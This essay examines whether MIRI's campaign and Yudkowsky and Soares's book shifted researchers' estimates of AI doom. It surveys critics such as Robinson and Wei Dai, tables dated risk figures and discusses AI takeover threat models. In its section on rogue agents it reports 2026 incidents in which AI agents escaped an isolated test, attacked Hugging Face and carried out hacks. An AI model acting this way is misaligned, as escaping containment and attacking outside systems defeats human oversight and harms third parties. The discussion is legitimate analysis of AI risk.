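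To illustrate his point with invented figures, suppose a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of success, while a modest safety law is certain to pass if people work on it instead.

| | Risk now | Risk after a halt | Expected gain from the campaign | Gain from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone close to MIRI's view | 95% | 20% | 3.75 points | 1 point |
| A moderate | 20% | 5% | 0.75 points | 4 points |

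Campaigning for the halt makes sense for someone who shares MIRI's estimate, but a moderate who does not share it would probably be making a mistake by copying MIRI and should work on the law instead. Mowshowitz thought smaller measures could matter more than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He advised people who agree with him to pursue those measures while saying they would also support the halt.

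He also pointed out that movements have often won by asking for things outside the Overton window, and gave the abolition of slavery as a good example and the imposition of Communism and Fascism as bad ones. These cases show that the approach can work, but not how often it does, because people forget most of the movements that asked for too much and got nothing.

### The complaint that certainty does harm

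Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the best-known complaint about the book's effect in a thread on X the week the book came out. He also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He was grateful to Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, but thought that presenting doom as a foregone conclusion didn't help anyone solve the problem.

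Robinson gave two reasons for accepting more uncertainty. If people are sure that AI will kill everyone, they give no weight to its possible benefits, such as longer lives and less poverty. And if they think only about extinction, they may overlook other dangers, such as mass surveillance or an authoritarian seizure of power. He cited 2022 estimates by AI researchers and by forecasters with strong records, which put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4% to 3%. He added that most people wouldn't accept even those odds for the people they love.

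Shlegeris shared the thread on LessWrong and thought Robinson was massively underrating the risk of an AI takeover. These opinions worried him because others rely on Robinson to hold Anthropic to good decisions. Several readers accused Robinson of misdescribing the book, which stresses that people can avoid doom by not building superintelligence. Another reader replied that Robinson and other moderates would still reject the book's estimate of the risk if superintelligence is built, because they seem to think that superintelligence built by present methods would probably not kill everyone.

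A reader who shared Robinson's uncertainty about extinction still rejected his first reason. The reader saw a choice between getting AI's benefits soon at a high risk and getting them later at a much lower one, which doesn't require counting the benefits as zero. The reader added that a slower pace would leave more time to deal with surveillance and power grabs. Someone else objected that a halt would itself risk tyranny, because governments would need intrusive control over computer chips, which people use for almost everything.

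MIRI has more trouble answering the same objector's argument that the United States and China would threaten war over a data centre only if they were nearly as sure of doom as Yudkowsky is. Governments that seek expert advice will find that researchers who worry about extinction disagree widely about how likely it is, which makes governments unlikely to adopt the most extreme view in the field. If this is right, MIRI's candour gets it attention but can't get it the treaty, at least until far more researchers agree with it.

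Mowshowitz considered Robinson's thread poor. He wrote that warning people about one danger doesn't stop them from noticing others, and that Robinson mostly objected to how confident the book sounded. He gave a similar answer to Clara Collier and William MacAskill, who both worried that the proposed halt distracts from more achievable measures. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares should say a halt is necessary because they believe it is.

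That defends their honesty, but it leaves open whether their certainty does harm. Robinson gave no example of anyone dropping a project because of the book. The closest thing to direct testimony is a comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy update from a reader who found MIRI's loss of hope in alignment demoralising but intended to keep working. The same reader thought people should do what they believe works, rather than trick others into trying something they themselves don't believe in.

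### Wei Dai's warning about credibility

Wei Dai raised a more specific worry when MIRI published that update in January 2024. He had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, when, he recalled, he thought it was overconfident that it could quickly build and align a powerful AI. He now thought it was probably overconfident in the opposite direction, about how hard alignment is. He doubted that anyone could be so certain so far in advance, and what he had read of MIRI's case hadn't convinced him.

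Dai put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about 50% too. If those two cases cover everything, his total is about 75% (50% plus half of the remaining 50%). He counted losing most of the future's potential value as doom, even if people survived, so the figure isn't comparable with an estimate of extinction. He thought the risk was more than enough to justify a pause, so his complaint was about how to argue for one.

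Dai thought MIRI was right to report its beliefs honestly, but that an organisation trying to change the world through mass communication also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. A researcher who makes a mistake in a blog post loses some credibility. If MIRI made the same mistake in a large campaign, he warned, everyone calling for a pause could end up "tainted by association".

An earlier comment in the same discussion, apparently also by Dai, described how this might happen. If MIRI concentrated on the message that alignment is extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress on it over the next few years, MIRI and its allies would look wrong, whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people couldn't detect. They might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen when they turned to other dangers from AI.

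The second possibility is worse, because MIRI could be right about alignment and still be discredited. Yudkowsky had complained that civilisation can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he was right, people also can't tell when bogus work has unfairly made him look foolish.

Readers and MIRI staff replied that MIRI should say what it believes and lose influence if it turns out to be wrong. This is a good rule for MIRI's own reputation, but it doesn't protect other campaigners. Someone who had always put the risk at 15% would still lose credibility because of MIRI's mistake. The rule also fails if the apparent progress is fake, because MIRI would then lose influence even though it was right.

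One staff member answered at greater length that MIRI didn't rest its whole case on alignment being extremely difficult. Yudkowsky's TED talk and TIME article stressed that nobody had solved alignment, without saying exactly how hard he thought it was. A policymaker can confirm fairly easily that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failing. It is much harder to confirm that a solution is generations away.

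MIRI would find it easier to retreat from these weaker claims. But apparent progress would seem to refute the claim that "nobody has solved alignment" first, so the answer only reduces the danger Dai described.

When the staff member asked what else MIRI should emphasise, Dai offered two messages that he used himself. The first was that philosophy is hard, which makes alignment and much else hard. The second was that people aren't safe either. He suggested that even if alignment succeeded, people would need to become much wiser before anyone could trust them with godlike powers. He admitted that he had little experience talking to people outside his circle.

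MIRI's staff member thought the second message could backfire badly. A government that hears about bad people misusing a controllable superintelligence may conclude that good people should build one first. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone could control the first superintelligences, so it saw the message as encouraging a race on a false premise. This reply is strong if MIRI is right about control. But Dai thought alignment might well succeed, and so also saw a risk in leaving out half of the danger.

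When the same worry about credibility came up after the book, Mowshowitz accepted that people would try to discredit all critics of AI by associating them with the most extreme view available. He thought this was already "priced in", because hostile opponents can always find or invent an extremist to point to. His answer works reasonably well for lobbyists, but a neutral official who listened to MIRI and then saw it make a conspicuous mistake would have good reason to grow wary of similar warnings.

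By late 2026, events had only partly tested Dai's warning. Some researchers, including David Dalrymple, had become more hopeful about alignment. But that summer, AI agents broke out of their restrictions and attacked other companies, which made MIRI look better to most people who were paying attention. The warning would face a harder test if AIs behaved well for a few years, which may not happen.

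Dai has since criticised the field from the other side as well, writing in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that early safety researchers made a clear mistake by not stressing that alignment might not be solvable in time without a long pause. Some later changed their minds about pausing, and he blamed them for not admitting the error publicly, since others may now repeat it. He favours a pause that could last several decades, partly because questions such as whether AIs are conscious may take that long to answer. Because he and MIRI want much the same thing, it is hard to dismiss his warning as a disguised argument for building AI.

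### An earlier warning that drew people into AI

Yudkowsky's warnings have already had an effect he didn't want. According to Transformer's review of the book, his early writing about the power of AI attracted some of the people who went on to build it. Greg Brockman read his work avidly before co-founding OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped start. Yudkowsky also introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

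These connections differ in strength. The introduction to Thiel helped directly, while Brockman might have founded an AI company without reading Yudkowsky. Altman also had some reason to enjoy the irony. But the history shows that people can accept MIRI's claim that AI will become enormously powerful and ignore its claim that everyone will die. Ambitious engineers who believe that AI will transform the world and that someone careful should build it have a motive to start a company.

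MIRI's recent campaign is less likely to have this effect on engineers, since by 2025 they hardly needed a book to learn that AI was important. But a political leader who learns that superintelligence would overpower any army may want to get it before a rival does. MIRI tries to prevent this by insisting that nobody could control superintelligence, but listeners may forget that part of the message. Transformer's reviewer worried instead that the book's prose and its talk of bombing data centres would keep it from being an effective warning.

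### Dated estimates from outside MIRI

What other researchers said, and when, is part of the evidence on whether MIRI influenced them. The table lists some of their estimates alongside Soares's. The outcomes and periods vary too much for a simple ranking.

| Person | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | January 2024 | About 75% (from his two figures) | Losing most of the future's value, with no time limit |
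| Nostream, a blogger | September 2025 | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | October 2026 | Above 50% | Humanity doesn't have a decade left |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover within one year |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Near 50% | AI takeover within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps |

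Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, gave his figure in a post replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but was worried about AIs that improve themselves until they become superintelligent. He didn't mention the book in that post or say whether his estimate had risen.

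Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the alarming statements of 2026 came from people who had been alarmed for years before they spoke publicly. MIRI might have helped them speak by making the subject less embarrassing to raise, without changing anyone's estimate. Hubinger had a more immediate reason to speak, because a colleague had just said in public what they both believed.

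Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center. He once led alignment at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

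EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his estimate applies if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A constant risk of about 21% a year would give about a 50% risk over three years, which fits his remark that the one-year risk without precautions is well above 10%. The yearly risk would probably rise over the period, as superintelligence became more likely.

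Christiano's one-year figures also allow a rough guess at how likely he thinks a takeover would be if superintelligence were built. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at full speed, then a takeover risk above 10% means that superintelligence would take over more than 30% of the time. A first-year risk of 21% would raise that to about 63%, which is still well below near-certainty but high enough that many people would call him a doomer.

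### Faster progress and the rogue agents

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano explained his alarm by citing hundreds of recent mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. His main short-term worry was that AI companies are increasingly automating their own research, which could quickly lead to AIs that people can't control.

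He also thought the companies' security was too weak. "Extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, he argued, an adversary could steal its methods and carry on. He therefore wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he expected to take at least several months and possibly a year. This pause would be far shorter than the one MIRI wants and has a different purpose. He admitted that few people shared his view.

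Other researchers and companies were giving similar reasons. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to develop ways to slow increasingly autonomous AI. In August Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe from AI doing its own research to be low, but it was less confident than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was warning investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The people giving these warnings had access to unreleased models and had much better evidence about the pace of progress than MIRI did.

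In the other major event, OpenAI's agents escaped in mid-2026 and attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own systems had carried out hacks. Yudkowsky and colleagues repeat a description of the OpenAI agents as a series of secret "civilizations" that were wiped out and restarted over the summer, in which agents debated, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group.

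TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news article on Coxon's resignation, reports that he saw incidents like the Hugging Face attack as a warning that could help AI companies coordinate, but feared that the global race would continue anyway.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview with Mowshowitz, suggests that the attack is more alarming the more careful OpenAI had been. If engineers left an obvious security hole, they can fix it next time. If they took sensible precautions and the AI got out anyway, the problem is deeper. Mowshowitz thought both explanations were partly true. He was horrified by the poor security but also grateful for it, because it let everyone see the failure at a time when it would have been easy to prevent. He worried that people would use the incompetence as an excuse to ignore the deeper problem.

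He called the episode both a total victory for LessWrong, in that events had gone as its writers predicted, and a total defeat. MIRI's influence is hard to separate from the influence of events. A researcher who had read MIRI's arguments would recognise that it had described agents seeking resources and evading control, and might reasonably trust it more afterwards. Without those arguments, the same researcher might have seen an unusually embarrassing software failure. But MIRI wasn't the only group to predict this kind of misbehaviour, so the incidents are a good reason to worry more about AI, though not much reason to move all the way to MIRI's estimate.

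### Telling deference from independent agreement

A researcher can come to agree with MIRI by deferring to it, by checking its argument and finding it sound, or by reaching a similar conclusion from other evidence. MIRI has influenced the researcher in the first two cases, but the agreement is worthless as a second opinion only if the researcher deferred. If 50 researchers defer to Yudkowsky, a policymaker who counts them as 50 experts is counting one opinion 50 times.

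The reasons people give are the best clue to whether they are deferring. Someone who defers tends to mention who holds a view, while someone who has thought it through can usually say which steps they accept and which they don't. Most of the book's favourable reviewers specified where they agreed and disagreed. Nielsen's main objection was that even a superintelligence that obeys its makers would be destabilising at best, a danger Yudkowsky and Soares discuss much less. Wildeford and Shlegeris named parts of the case they rejected. Nobody in the responses Mowshowitz describes reports raising a doom estimate because of the book.

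Christiano shares some of MIRI's reasons but reaches a different conclusion. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AIs will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, a hope Yudkowsky and Soares consider almost worthless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined nearly the same world in 2016. MIRI's campaign began in 2023, so he can't have got a view he already held in 2016 from it, though MIRI's earlier research may have helped to form that view.

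The same goes for Hubinger, who knew MIRI's arguments from the inside long before the book. If MIRI shaped his views, it probably did so as a research institute. His post doesn't show how much of his estimate comes from his time at MIRI and how much from what he has seen at Anthropic.

Researchers' estimates are weaker evidence of MIRI's influence than the reasons they give. The estimates don't cluster near 95%, as we would expect if researchers were adopting MIRI's figure wholesale, but partial deference would be hard to detect. Suppose a researcher whose own estimate is 5% gives one-tenth of the weight to Yudkowsky's view, which they take to be 95%. Their new estimate is 0.9 × 5% plus 0.1 × 95%, or 14%, which is nearly three times as high but still looks moderate. Some of the people in the 10–20% range could have reached their estimates this way.

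One person's figures can also differ too much for the comparison to work. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%. The second figure is close to what Soares now says, but Hinton gave it more than a year before the book came out.

Timing can help separate the campaign's effect from that of the incidents. The book's effect should be clearest between September 2025, when it appeared, and May 2026, when the agents began to escape, because the incidents can explain only later changes. If the book moved researchers, some of them should have reported higher estimates in those months. But AI was also improving throughout, so a rise before May 2026 wouldn't prove that the book caused it.

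Where people gave a date and reason for changing their estimates of AI doom, the changes mostly don't seem to result from MIRI's campaign. Mowshowitz had already become more worried by around August 2025, a month before publication. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* attributes this to American policy on selling chips to China and to alignment problems caused by reinforcement learning, the method of training AIs by rewarding success. At the time, he expected powerful AI slightly later than he had before. By November 2026 he was writing that even people who had expected fast progress had underestimated it. Dalrymple's estimate fell sharply, whereas deference to MIRI would have raised it.

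Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was unusually open about another researcher's influence on him. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote on 17 November that recent events had already led him to expect transformative changes within months rather than years. Christiano's interview, published the day before, pushed him further. He gave Christiano's arguments, but also wrote that Christiano's standing in the field meant his words "carry considerable weight". This is at least partly deference, and it is sensible because Christiano sees things from OpenAI's board that most people don't. But Häggström was deferring to Christiano rather than to MIRI's founders, and about when superintelligence will arrive, which is a separate question from how likely it is to kill everyone.

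People can defer to low estimates too. Robinson supported his doubts about the book by citing forecasters and AI researchers who put the risk at 3% or less, and Mowshowitz criticised him for arguing from what others believe. A researcher who had never examined the case for doom could cite an authority for almost any estimate between 1% and 99%.

These researchers are all prominent and had known MIRI's views for years, so they are the ones least likely to defer to MIRI. A survey comparing them with people who joined the field after 2023 would be a better test, because many newcomers heard MIRI's conclusion before forming their own.
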